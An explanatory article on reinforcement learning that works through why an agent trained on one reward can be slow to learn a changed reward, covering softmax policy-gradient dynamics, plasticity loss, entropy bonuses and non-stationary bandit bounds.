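# Why learning one reward quickly can make it harder to learn the next

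## What happens when an agent's reward changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that represents how good the result was. Training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more frequent, at the expense of other behaviour. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play video games and control simulated robots, and AI companies use it to shape the answers of language models.

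An agent's reward can change, for example when a designer corrects a faulty scoring rule or a robot gets a new job. An agent that was good at the old task then has to learn a new one, and it sometimes learns more slowly than an untrained agent. Several faults can cause this slowdown, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### Two actions and a changing reward

The smallest example has one situation and two actions, A and B. At first, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. Later, the reward changes and B becomes the better choice. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A new agent might choose A and B equally often, but after enough training on the first reward, it might choose A 999 times in 1,000 and B only once.

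Many agents also keep a value estimate for each action, a running forecast of the reward it will bring. In on-policy learning, the agent learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. Each choice of action A therefore improves the estimate for A but gives no information about the reward action B would have brought. Unlike a pupil who can check an answer key after a mistake, the agent sees only the reward for the action it took.

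A reward shift changes which behaviour earns reward but leaves the rest of the environment the same. Suppose the reward for behaviour A drops to 0 and the reward for behaviour B rises to 1. The next time the agent chooses A, it gets nothing. This is an observed shift, meaning that the agent's existing behaviour now earns less reward or none. The agent can tell from its own rewards that something has changed, although it has yet to discover that it should switch to B.

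Suppose instead that the reward for A stays at 1 and the reward for B rises to 2. This is an unobserved shift, one that affects only behaviour the agent has almost stopped trying. If the agent chooses B with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of never choosing B in its next 1,000 actions. Until it chooses B, its rewards are the same as before the change.

### Quick estimates and steady ones

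Even when the change is in plain view, the agent's learning rule has to weigh new rewards against old ones. The usual rule for updating an estimate Q after a reward R is

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

where the step size α sets how far each reward moves the estimate. If α equals 1/n at the nth reward, Q is the plain average of all rewards so far. With a constant α, recent rewards count most and the influence of old ones fades.

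In the observed shift, suppose A has given a reward of 1 a thousand times in a row and now gives 0. After k zeros the plain average is 1,000/(1,000 + k), so it takes 1,000 zeros to fall to 0.5. A constant step size of 0.1 multiplies the estimate by 0.9 at each zero, so the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven zeros (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

The drawback of a constant step size is that the estimate stays noisy. Suppose the reward for A varies at random around a steady mean. A plain average of n independent rewards has a variance equal to the reward variance divided by n, so after 1,000 rewards it is 0.1% of the reward variance, and it keeps shrinking. With a constant step size α, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the reward variance, however long the agent trains. For α = 0.1 that is about 5%, the same as for a plain average of 19 rewards.

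| Estimate of A after 1,000 rewards of 1 | Zeros needed to reach 0.5 | Noise variance, as a share of reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step size 0.1 | 7 | 5.3%, permanently |
| Constant step size 0.01 | 69 | 0.5%, permanently |
| Plain average | 1,000 | 0.1%, still shrinking |

The estimate for B does not change while the agent keeps choosing A, whatever the step size. An agent that settles on A sooner also stops collecting information about B sooner, so it may not relearn quickly, even though the step-size arithmetic alone implies that a fast learner would.

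### Three different failures

If the agent has trained for a long time since the shift and still does not get the reward for B, it may simply not be trying B. In that case, its ability to learn may be intact, and a few tries of B would fix the problem.

Alternatively, the agent may try B and fail to learn from the result. Most current agents store their policies and estimates in a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A network can lose plasticity, which is the ability to learn new things from further training, so that it learns less well even from data supplied to it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a software toolkit for studying this problem, point out that it arises with the move from simple tables of values to deep networks.

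The agent may instead learn B well but forget A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it matters if the old reward comes back. All three failures produce a low score on some task, which is one reason people confuse them.

*Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, by Denker and Gepperth, describes a small experiment in which a simulated robot with a camera earned reward for approaching coloured cubes. Touching the red cube was punished in the first task and earned a reward of 10 in the third, although the cube looked the same both times. The cube's mass also changed, so the reward was not the only difference. Because approaching the cube earned reward throughout, a robot that always stopped short of touching it would never have observed the change. To deal with this, Denker and Gepperth made the robot act at random 80% of the time at the start of each new task, then gradually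 lowered that share to 20%.

Once exploration was taken care of, the old data became the obstacle. The robot learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that an agent keeps training on. After the third task, a robot whose buffer could hold 1,000 steps averaged 17.1 on the new red-cube task, where the best possible score was about 18, but −1.35 on the old task, where the best was about 8. A robot whose buffer could hold 50,000 steps, enough for every task in the experiment, still averaged 8.9 on the old task but only 8.7 on the new one, roughly the score for approaching the cube and then holding back. Each average covers only three runs, but the gap is wide.

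The −1.35 may not be a failure. No policy can both touch and avoid the same cube when given the same picture, so the robot had to give up the old behaviour to learn the new one. Forgetting would clearly have been a loss if the two tasks had used cubes of different colours.

Stability is a learner's ability to keep what it has learned while it learns something else, and it can conflict with plasticity. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" to a 1980 paper by Grossberg about the brain, which has to learn quickly without wiping out what it already knows. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, applied the idea to artificial systems that learn to recognise patterns, which must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events but stable when events are irrelevant or often repeated. Some machine-learning papers,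 such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023), instead credit the dilemma to a 1989 study by McCloskey and Cohen. Grossberg does not treat all forgetting as bad. The motor settings that suit an infant's body are useless for controlling an adult's, so a brain that kept them would move the body badly.

### The fresh-agent baseline

We can judge whether an agent relearns slowly by comparing it with a fresh-agent baseline, a newly initialised agent that trains only on the new reward, with the same learning settings. Suppose the fresh agent needs 500 actions before it chooses B nine times in ten. Earlier training did harm if the earlier-trained agent needs 5,000 actions after the shift, and helped if it needs 100. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) uses a similar comparison to define lost plasticity, which occurs when training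 can no longer improve a network as effectively as it would a freshly initialised one.

The fall in reward just after a shift reflects how closely the old behaviour fitted the old reward, so it cannot replace a comparison with a fresh agent. When A stops giving reward, an agent that chooses A 999 times in 1,000 loses nearly all its reward at once, even if its network could learn B in ten tries. In an unobserved shift, the agent's reward does not fall at all, but it may keep getting a reward of 1 indefinitely while a fresh agent climbs to 2.

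Network resets also show that low reward is different from low plasticity. Some researchers restore plasticity by periodically replacing a network's trained parameters with new random ones. In the simulated control tasks that Maheshwari and colleagues used, performance dropped sharply after such resets, when the network should have been at its most plastic.

No one has a direct measure of plasticity. Maheshwari and colleagues use performance as a proxy because the underlying cause of plasticity loss is unknown, and Yuan and colleagues call the accurate measurement of plasticity an open research question. The comparison with a fresh agent needs care, because a fresh agent differs from the old one in two ways: it has new parameters, and it still tries both actions equally often. If it learns B faster, either difference could be the reason.

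### Telling an untried action from an untrainable network

An experimenter can find out by overriding the policy, making the agent choose B a few hundred times, and training its network on the results. A new network then trains on the same records. If the old network learns as quickly as the new one, the agent's trouble was that it never tried B. If the old network learns more slowly, it has lost plasticity.

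Nikishin and colleagues ran an experiment of this type, except that the agent's policy changed rather than its reward. They trained an agent on the Atari game *Up n Down* for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected a fixed set of game states and the total reward that followed each state (with later rewards counting for less). They then trained a network to predict those totals, one set after another. The network could fit every set if they gave it new random parameters each time, but when it kept its parameters from one set to the next, it took longer and longer to reduce its errors. Poor exploration cannot explain the difference, because the data did not depend on anything the network did.

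The other way is to keep the behaviour and change the network. An experimenter trains a newly initialised network to reproduce the old agent's action probabilities, then trains both agents on the new reward. Both choose B equally rarely at first, so if the copy learns B and the original does not, the original's network is probably the cause. If neither learns B, the narrow policy they share may be the cause.

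Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a procedure for the copying:

1. Train the current network, the "teacher", by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Create a "student" network with new random parameters.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates in the situations that the teacher encounters.
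4. Discard the teacher, continue training with the student, and repeat the cycle as often as needed.

They wanted agents to perform better in unfamiliar surroundings, and using their procedure as a diagnostic test requires some care. The student also trains on the reward itself while it copies the teacher. This helps prevent a drop in performance at the handover but lets the student's behaviour drift from the teacher's, and even a small drift matters. If the copy chose B once in 100 actions instead of once in 1,000, it would have ten times as many chances to discover the new reward, and an experimenter could easily blame the old network for a difference caused by exploration.

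Nikishin and colleagues avoid this problem with a technique that they call plasticity injection. They freeze the last layers of the trained network and add two identical sets of new random layers, of which only one can learn. The output of the network becomes

old layers (frozen) + new layers (trainable) − new layers (frozen)

At first the two new terms cancel exactly, so the agent behaves as it did before. The number of trainable parameters also stays the same. If the agent then improves while an unmodified copy does not, the added plasticity is the most likely reason.

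Nikishin and colleagues tried this on 57 Atari games, and the results varied. In both *Phoenix* and *Assault*, the agent's score had stopped rising. Injection doubled the final score in *Phoenix*, which suggests that the network had been limiting it, but made no difference in *Assault*. They found that at around 2,800 points, *Assault* enters a phase in which the agent needs an action that had been irrelevant until then. The agent is then in a similar position to the two-action agent that has almost stopped choosing B.

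Nikishin and colleagues cautiously call lost plasticity their best interpretation of the successes. The failures require even more caution, because an agent that never tries the necessary action gives new layers nothing to learn from. The network in *Assault* could therefore also have lost plasticity, even though injection didn't reveal it. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to make the agent take that action and see whether its network learned from the result.

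## Why raising one action's probability lowers the others

When an agent chooses between actions A and B, their probabilities add up to one, so every update that makes A more likely makes B less likely. An agent that chooses A 999 times in 1,000 got there through many small updates, and after a reward shift it needs further updates to undo them. The size of each update also depends on the probabilities, so a policy that has almost stopped choosing B changes very slowly.

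### The softmax update

Many agents that choose from a fixed list of actions use a softmax policy. It keeps one score, called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a and θ(a) is its logit. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If A's logit is higher than B's by u, the agent is e^u times as likely to choose A as B, so a gap of 6.9 corresponds to odds of about 999 to 1.

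Policy gradient is a training method that moves the logits in the direction that raises the policy's average reward fastest. Write J for the average reward, the sum of π(b)r(b) over all actions. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) by π(a)(1 − π(a)) times that increase, and lowers each other π(b) by π(a)π(b) times it. Adding up the effects on J gives

rate of change of θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, which is how much better its reward is than the policy's average. Each action's logit therefore changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derive this rule in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* and point out its weakness, which is that an action that is poor at first and improves later recovers slowly because its probability is low.

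### How long two actions take to swap places

Suppose A pays 1 and B pays 0, and let p be the probability of A. The average reward is p, so A has an advantage of 1 − p and B has an advantage of −p. A's logit rises at the rate p(1 − p) and B's falls at the same rate, so the gap u grows at 2p(1 − p). Written in terms of u, that rate is 1/(1 + cosh u), where cosh u = (e^u + e^−u)/2. Starting from even odds, the time needed to reach a gap of u is

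t = u + sinh u

where sinh u = (e^u − e^−u)/2. One unit of time is roughly one update with a learning rate of 1, or ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1. The agent takes about 6.6 units to reach 90%, 54 to reach 99% and 506 to reach 99.9%. Each further nine costs roughly ten times as much training as the last.

If the rewards are then swapped, so that A gives a reward of 0 and B gives 1, the gap shrinks at exactly the rate it grew before, and returning to even odds takes as long as the first training did. A fresh agent starts at even odds and needs 6.6 units to choose B nine times in ten. The agent that reached 99.9% on the old reward needs 506 units to get back to even odds and then the same 6.6, so it takes about 77 times as long. The agent consists of only two numbers, so the delay can't come from a neural network losing plasticity.

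A's logit falls slowly once A stops being rewarded because an advantage is relative to the policy's own average reward. An agent that chooses A 99.9% of the time now has an average reward of only 0.001, so A's reward of 0 is barely below average. In general, A's advantage is −(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, where p is the probability of choosing A, so the more often the agent chooses A, the less the update penalizes A. Lowering A's reward further speeds up the return only in proportion to the difference between the rewards. If A's reward is −9 instead of 0, that difference is ten times as large and the return takes 51 units instead of 506. A fresh agent would also learn ten times faster from those rewards, so the earlier-trained agent would still be 77 times slower.

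### What the agent learns from one action at a time

The calculation so far has used the rewards of both actions at every step, but an on-policy agent sees only the reward R of the action it chose. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper on this kind of learning, gives the sampled rule. The agent changes the logit of the chosen action a by η(1 − π(a))R, where η is the learning rate, and the logit of every other action b by −ηπ(b)R. The average of this update over the agent's choices is the same as the earlier update.

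If the agent chooses A with probability 99.9% and the learning rate is 1, a reward of −1 for A lowers A's logit by only 0.001. A reward of 1 for B raises B's logit by 0.999, but the agent tries B only about once in 1,000 actions.

Most agents also subtract a baseline from the reward before they update. The baseline is a reference level, commonly a running average of past rewards. If every sample is A and every reward is 1, the baseline settles at 1, the difference is zero, and the policy stops changing. In an unobserved shift, the policy therefore stays the same until the agent happens to choose B. Without a baseline, each reward of 1 would raise A's probability and lower B's further.

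A baseline helps only briefly in an observed shift. When A starts paying 0, the first reward is 1 below the baseline, but the baseline then starts to fall too. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the shortfalls are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, adding up to 10. Each shortfall moves each logit towards the other by 0.001 of its size, so the gap between them, which starts at 6.9, closes by only 0.02 in total. By then the baseline is close to 0, so further zeros from A have almost no effect, and the agent has to wait until it samples B.

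### Natural policy gradient

The factor π(a) causes the slow return, so an obvious remedy is to remove it. Natural policy gradient does this for a softmax policy, because it measures the size of an update by how much the probabilities change rather than the logits. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to its action's advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gap between the logits grows by 1 per unit of time, and B's probability falls roughly as e^−t.

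| A's probability when the rewards swap | Time to return to even odds, ordinary policy gradient | Time to return to even odds, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 506 | 6.9 |

If the agent knows both rewards, natural policy gradient returns to even odds much faster than ordinary policy gradient does from the same policy. But it also moves much further from even odds in the same amount of training. After 20 units of training, B's probability is about 2 in a billion under natural policy gradient and about 3% under ordinary policy gradient. Both agents then need another 20 units to return to even odds.

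Hennes and colleagues tested an actual reward switch in the game of matching pennies. The learner won 1 if its choice of heads or tails matched its opponent's and lost 1 otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and after each round the learner saw what every action would have earned. Hennes and colleagues compared ordinary policy gradient with Hedge, an older algorithm that uses each action's total past reward as its logit, which here amounts to natural policy gradient. Hedge did better, and the difference became much larger when they added a third action that always lost. With that action added, ordinary policy gradient's regret, meaning how much less reward it earned than the best single action would have, grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant.

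A useless action can make the return to tails much slower, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the learner strongly favours heads, and tails and the losing action each have a small probability q. While heads is winning, its logit rises at about 4q and the logit for tails falls at about 2q, so the gap grows at 6q. After the switch, heads falls at only 2q and tails rises at 2q, where q is now the probability of tails, so the gap closes at 4q. The return therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as the original training. Since that training took 40% of the rounds, the return uses up the remaining 60%. Without the third action, the gap grows and closes at the same rate, so the return takes only another 40% and leaves a fifth of the rounds for playing tails.

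Hedge does not always adapt well, however. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), the payoffs of a rock-paper-scissors game changed every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and the closely related replicator dynamics, a model of how successful strategies spread through a population, slowed sharply after a change, while another method, BNN, adjusted quickly. The paper attributes the slowdown to such methods' reliance on averages over time, which still include the earlier phases of the game.

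A more serious problem appears when the agent sees only the reward for the action it takes. Suppose both agents train for 20 units, B then becomes the better action without any signal to the agents, and a baseline keeps each policy constant. The agent trained by ordinary policy gradient takes 34 actions on average to first choose B, while the agent trained by natural policy gradient takes about 485 million.

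Sampling also makes the natural update erratic. To estimate all the rewards without bias from one sample, an agent has to divide the observed reward by the probability of the action it chose. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels out in ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies by the same probability, but not in the natural-gradient-style update that Hennes and colleagues proposed. If the agent tries B when B's probability is 0.001 and gets a reward of 1, the natural update moves B's logit by 1,000 times the learning rate.

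The choice of baseline can therefore affect which action the agent settles on. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared two baselines for natural policy gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. One baseline was higher than the other, but both gave the same average update and the same amount of noise. All 15 runs with the higher baseline approached the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. With a low baseline, almost any reward counts as a success, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, whereas a high baseline makes it more likely to try something else. In a two-action version with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action, and larger learning rates made this more common.

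### How fast an algorithm commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this tendency by its committal rate. If the agent happened to choose the same action a at every step, forever, the total probability of the other actions, 1 − π(a), would shrink towards zero. The committal rate is the largest power α for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, because the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially.

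Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The chance that the agent never leaves a bad action is the product of that action's probabilities at every future step. If the chance of choosing another action shrinks like 1/t, those chances sum to infinity and the product is zero, so the agent is bound to try another action eventually. If it shrinks like e^−t, the sum is finite and the agent may repeat the bad action forever. Mei and colleagues show that this can happen with any action under sampled natural policy gradient.

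They also prove a trade-off between speed and reliability. Under a mild technical condition, an algorithm that commits to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action can be guaranteed to reach the best policy or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. An algorithm could avoid this trade-off if it were somehow given in advance how good the best reward is.

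These proofs assume that rewards are noiseless. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that ordinary softmax policy gradient also reaches the best action from noisy rewards if the learning rate is a small enough constant. *Small steps no more* extended this to any constant learning rate, if no two actions have the same average reward. As an action's probability π(a) approaches 1, the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks the updates, which slows the policy's commitment to that action.

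An agent trained on an old reward would therefore eventually find the new best action, at least in a problem with one situation and no neural network. But the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. In the earlier example of the unobserved shift, with A at 99.9%, a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, each reward of 1 for A adds about 2 to the odds against B. The agent has an even chance of trying B within about 1,500 actions, but a 10% chance of still not having tried it after 49,500. It is certain to try B eventually, yet the average wait is infinite. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average is about 1,250 actions. Under natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, the chance that the agent ever tries B again is about 1 in 630.

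### How worse actions protect a mediocre one

With three or more actions, the best action's probability can fall even when the agent knows every reward. The actions affect one another through the average reward, and the most probable action benefits most.

Raising one action's probability can lower another's even when both are equally good. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that if two options both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with the higher probability pulls further ahead throughout training, because the difference between their values of e^−θ stays constant. Suppose X and Y both earn a reward of 1, Z earns 0, and their starting probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. By the time Z has fallen to 1%, X has reached about 85% and Y has dropped to 14%. If the reward for X later disappears,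 Y is the obvious replacement, but the agent will have mostly stopped choosing it.

When the favoured action is only second best, the effect can keep the agent stuck on it. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.5%, 99% and 0.5%. The average reward is 0.8965, so the second action has an advantage of only 0.0035, while the best action has an advantage of 0.1035. But each action's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so the second action's logit rises nearly seven times as fast as the best action's. The second action is above average only because the worst action lowers the average. Without the worst action, the second action would be below average and its probability would begin to fall.

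Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, used these three rewards to show how much the starting policy matters. When the best, second-best and worst actions started with probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), ordinary policy gradient came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it needed more than 7,000. In both cases the agent at first chose the worst action 94% of the time and soon learned to avoid it. But in the slow case, the second-best action started out five times as likely as the best one, so the policy came to favor it first and got stuck choosing it. Near that policy, the best action's logit begins to rise faster than the second-best's only once the best action is at least four times as likely as the worst. This threshold is higher when the top two rewards are closer together.

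The slowdown can be far worse in tasks with many steps. *Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Li and colleagues constructed a task in which the time ordinary softmax policy gradient takes can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent has to plan. An exact planning method needs only as many steps as the same task has situations.

These papers study bad starting points, and a policy trained on an old reward is one. The exact update depends only on the current policy and rewards, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher chose the probabilities or earlier training produced them. Training on an old reward that was much higher for the third action, and slightly higher for the second than the first, could leave an agent at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). If the rewards then changed to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent would need the same 7,000 iterations.

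### Delightful Policy Gradient

When an agent tries a bad action, ordinary policy gradient lowers that action's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. Nearly all of the increase goes to the favoured action, so a failure elsewhere strengthens the trap. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposes to mute such failures. The method multiplies the update from each chosen action by a gate between 0 and 1:

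gate = 1 / (1 + e^−(advantage × surprisal))

The surprisal is −log π(a), which is large for rare actions, and Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight". An action with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. If its reward is 1 above average, the gate is 0.999 and the update is almost unchanged. If its reward is 1 below average, the gate is 0.001 and the update is almost zero. For an action that the agent nearly always chooses, the gate stays near one half whatever the reward. Osband reasons that the agent gains little from making an action it already avoids even less likely, whereas a rare success is worth repeating, and repeating it gives the agent more chances to learn from it.

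In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) tried the method on the rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 from the bad starting point, and it escaped far sooner than ordinary policy gradient. They also prove that the trap disappears near any policy that almost always makes the same wrong choice, as long as the best action has a reasonable share of the remaining probability, because the best action's logit then always rises faster than the favoured one's. For a strict version of the method, which discards every below-average action, they prove a limit on how long the policy can stay in this region before the best action catches up. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the best action, but is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all the actions other than the favoured one.

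That second factor matters after a reward shift because Delightful Policy Gradient removes the harm that worse actions do but does not make the agent try B more often. When there are only two actions and the agent chooses A 99.9% of the time, the gated update closes the gap almost exactly as fast as the ordinary update. The gate also does not shorten the wait in an unobserved shift, because it can act on B's reward only after the agent has chosen B.

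Mei and Osband came closest to testing a reward shift in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then rewarded it for correct answers for another 10,000 steps. The final error rate rose steadily with the length of the wrong training under ordinary policy gradient, but stayed flat under Delightful Policy Gradient. Both methods started from networks with the same kind of training, so the update rule, rather than a loss of plasticity, probably caused most of the ordinary method's failures. The first stage used labelled examples rather than rewards, so the experiment did not quite test an agent relearning after a reward shift.

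The proofs assume that the agent can adjust each situation's logits separately. Mei and Osband show that the method can go wrong when situations share parameters, because the rare failures it mutes in one situation may carry information that the agent needs in another. In their counterexample, a single parameter sets the probability p of a risky action in two equally common situations. The risky action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and the safe action earns 0 in both. The risky action loses on average, so the best choice is never to take it, and ordinary policy gradient learns this. The strict version of Delightful Policy Gradient ignores the below-average result of −100 and settles at p = 1/11, where it loses about 4.1 per attempt on average. The usual version settles near p = 0.116.

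*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) explains that the gate deliberately biases the update and does not respond in proportion to the advantage. The method is therefore also more sensitive than ordinary policy gradient to the reward scale and baseline a designer chooses. Multiplying every reward by ten makes ordinary updates ten times larger, but in this method it also changes the gates, so the policy may move in a different direction.

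### Paying the agent to stay unpredictable

A designer can instead prevent the policy from becoming so narrow in the first place. Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over its actions. Entropy regularisation adds this measure to the reward, multiplied by a constant τ, so that the agent maximises

average reward + τ × entropy

The extra term acts like a bonus of −τ log π(a) for each action, which grows as the action becomes less likely, so training no longer drives B's probability towards zero. Mei and colleagues (2020) explain that the policy that maximises the new total is a softmax of the rewards divided by τ.

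With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.2, the gap between the logits can't exceed 5, so the agent keeps choosing B about 0.7% of the time, however long it trains. If the rewards then swap, the bonus also speeds up the return, and the agent needs about 45 units of time to get back to even odds. If the rewards don't swap, these choices of B are mistakes, and raising τ to 0.5 increases them to 12% of actions.

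This bias does more harm when rewards are close together. With τ = 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent ends up choosing the best action only 62% of the time and the second best 37% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.02 would make the agent almost always choose the best action, but the logit gap between the best and worst actions could then grow to 45, and the agent would in practice never try the worst one again. No single value of τ makes the agent reliably prefer the best action to the second best and also keeps it trying the third.

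When the agent knows all the rewards, entropy regularisation also speeds up learning. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then approaches its target exponentially fast, while ordinary policy gradient can converge no faster than 1/t. To deal with the bias, they suggest either training with regularisation until the best action leads and then switching it off, or reducing τ gradually. They have only partial results for the second method. Both methods have a drawback when rewards shift, because the policy can narrow as before once the bonus is gone.

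Entropy regularisation also spreads an agent's choices regardless of what the agent knows. In the two-action example, the agent tries B once in 149 actions whether it has tried B ten times or ten million times. Mei and colleagues also criticise this kind of exploration for not responding to the agent's uncertainty about the rewards.

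## How a narrow policy stops gathering evidence about alternatives

An agent could explore more efficiently than it would with an entropy bonus by concentrating on the actions it knows least about. Researchers study how to do this using multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and sees only the reward for that arm. The agent that chooses between A and B faces a bandit with two arms.

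The usual measure of success is regret, taken here against whichever arm is best at the time. When rewards never change, a learner can keep its regret very low. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, for example, choose the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(c ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the arm, so the learner soon rules out a clearly worse arm and goes back to it only occasionally. Its regret grows in proportion to ln T, which is only about 14 for a million rounds.

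### The cost of rarely trying an arm

A learner that rarely tries an arm can take a long time to notice that the arm has improved. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a lower limit on what this costs. They start with a bandit in which arm 1 is always the best. They then make a worse arm, arm K, the best for one randomly placed period, after which it returns to its old rewards. Averaged over the possible periods,

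expected regret with the change ≥ C × T / (expected regret without the change)

where C depends on the rewards but not on T.

The theorem applies to learners that, when nothing changes, try arm K between 64/(9α) and T/(4α) times on average. Here α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's old and new reward distributions, which measures how much a single reward helps to distinguish them. If arm K's chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0 rises from 30% to 90%, α is about 1.03, and over T = 1,000,000 rounds the theorem covers any learner that tries the arm between 7 and about 242,000 times on average. Learners outside that range also do badly, because they either almost never try the arm or spend a large share of their rounds on it.

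The learner's evidence of the change is limited to α times the number of tries it makes during the period, and with too little evidence it has to behave almost as if nothing had changed. Garivier and Moulines therefore divide the T rounds into equal blocks, sized so that the learner would normally try arm K only 16/(9α) times in each. If the learner tries the arm 70 times in a million rounds, a block is about 24,600 rounds long and contains 1.7 tries on average. So few rewards can't reliably distinguish a 30% arm from a 90% arm, so the learner misses the change for a substantial part of the block. The block can be longer if the learner normally tries the arm less often.

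If T = 1,000,000 and we ignore the constant C, a learner whose regret is about 14 when nothing changes must have a regret of at least about 72,000 when arm K improves. For a learner whose regret is 1,000 when nothing changes, that minimum is only about 1,000. C can be well below 1, so the actual regrets may be smaller, but the first learner's minimum is still about 72 times the second's. This tradeoff also means that no learner can keep both kinds of regret much below √T, which is 1,000 here.

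This limit applies to every learner because the proof depends only on how often the learner tries the arm. Even an agent with a perfectly plastic network would face it in an unobserved shift. A better update rule can speed up the slow return of a softmax policy, but the agent still can't learn from rewards it never sees.

The same trade-off holds even when rewards have no noise. Garivier and Moulines's theorem doesn't cover this case, because α is infinite when a single reward reveals the change, but Zhang (2026) proves the trade-off for it in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*. The learner in Zhang's problem knows all the starting rewards and knows that one inferior arm may improve by a certain amount, but not which arm, or whether or when it will improve. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 0 and may later start to give 1. The learner can try B at random at a fixed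 rate and switch to it permanently after the first 1. Zhang proves that, with a suitable rate, no other method does better by more than a constant factor.

| Expected tries of B in a million rounds | Reward lost if B never improves | Average wait once B improves | Reward lost during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 35,700 rounds | 17,900 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 rounds | 500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 rounds | 50 |

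### When old evidence outweighs new

Trying B again may not be enough, because B's old rewards can still hold down the learner's estimate of it. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, studied learners that keep all their past rewards. One of them, ε-greedy, chooses a random arm with probability ε and otherwise chooses the arm with the highest average. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 0 at first and 1 later. B's average reaches 0.5 only after B has given as many 1s as it gave 0s. At the same rate of exploration, that takes about as long as the whole period before the change.

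With a higher ε, the learner collects the new rewards faster, but it has also collected more zeros beforehand. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single change can leave ε-greedy with a regret of at least T/8, whatever ε is. They construct a similar case for UCB. All arms give a reward of 0 for a long time, then one starts to give 1 and the others start to give a small amount. If the learner happens to try one of the others first, that arm's average rises just enough to keep it ahead of the arms the learner hasn't tried since the change. With two arms and a long enough run, the expected regret is more than 15% of T.

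A policy can also be slow to adapt to a change in the rewards it is receiving. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms for 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 50% throughout. Arm 3 gave the same reward with a probability of 40%, which rose to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back to 40% at round 5,000. UCB found the improved arm quickly because its estimate of arm 3's reward was still very uncertain. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to arm 1, even though it was choosing arm 3 and receiving lower rewards.

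### Forgetting old rewards

Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that reduce the influence of old data. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of each past reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in every round. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds. Both methods treat n, the number of times the learner has tried an arm, in the same way. When the learner neglects an arm, that arm's n falls and its uncertainty bonus rises until the learner tries it again.

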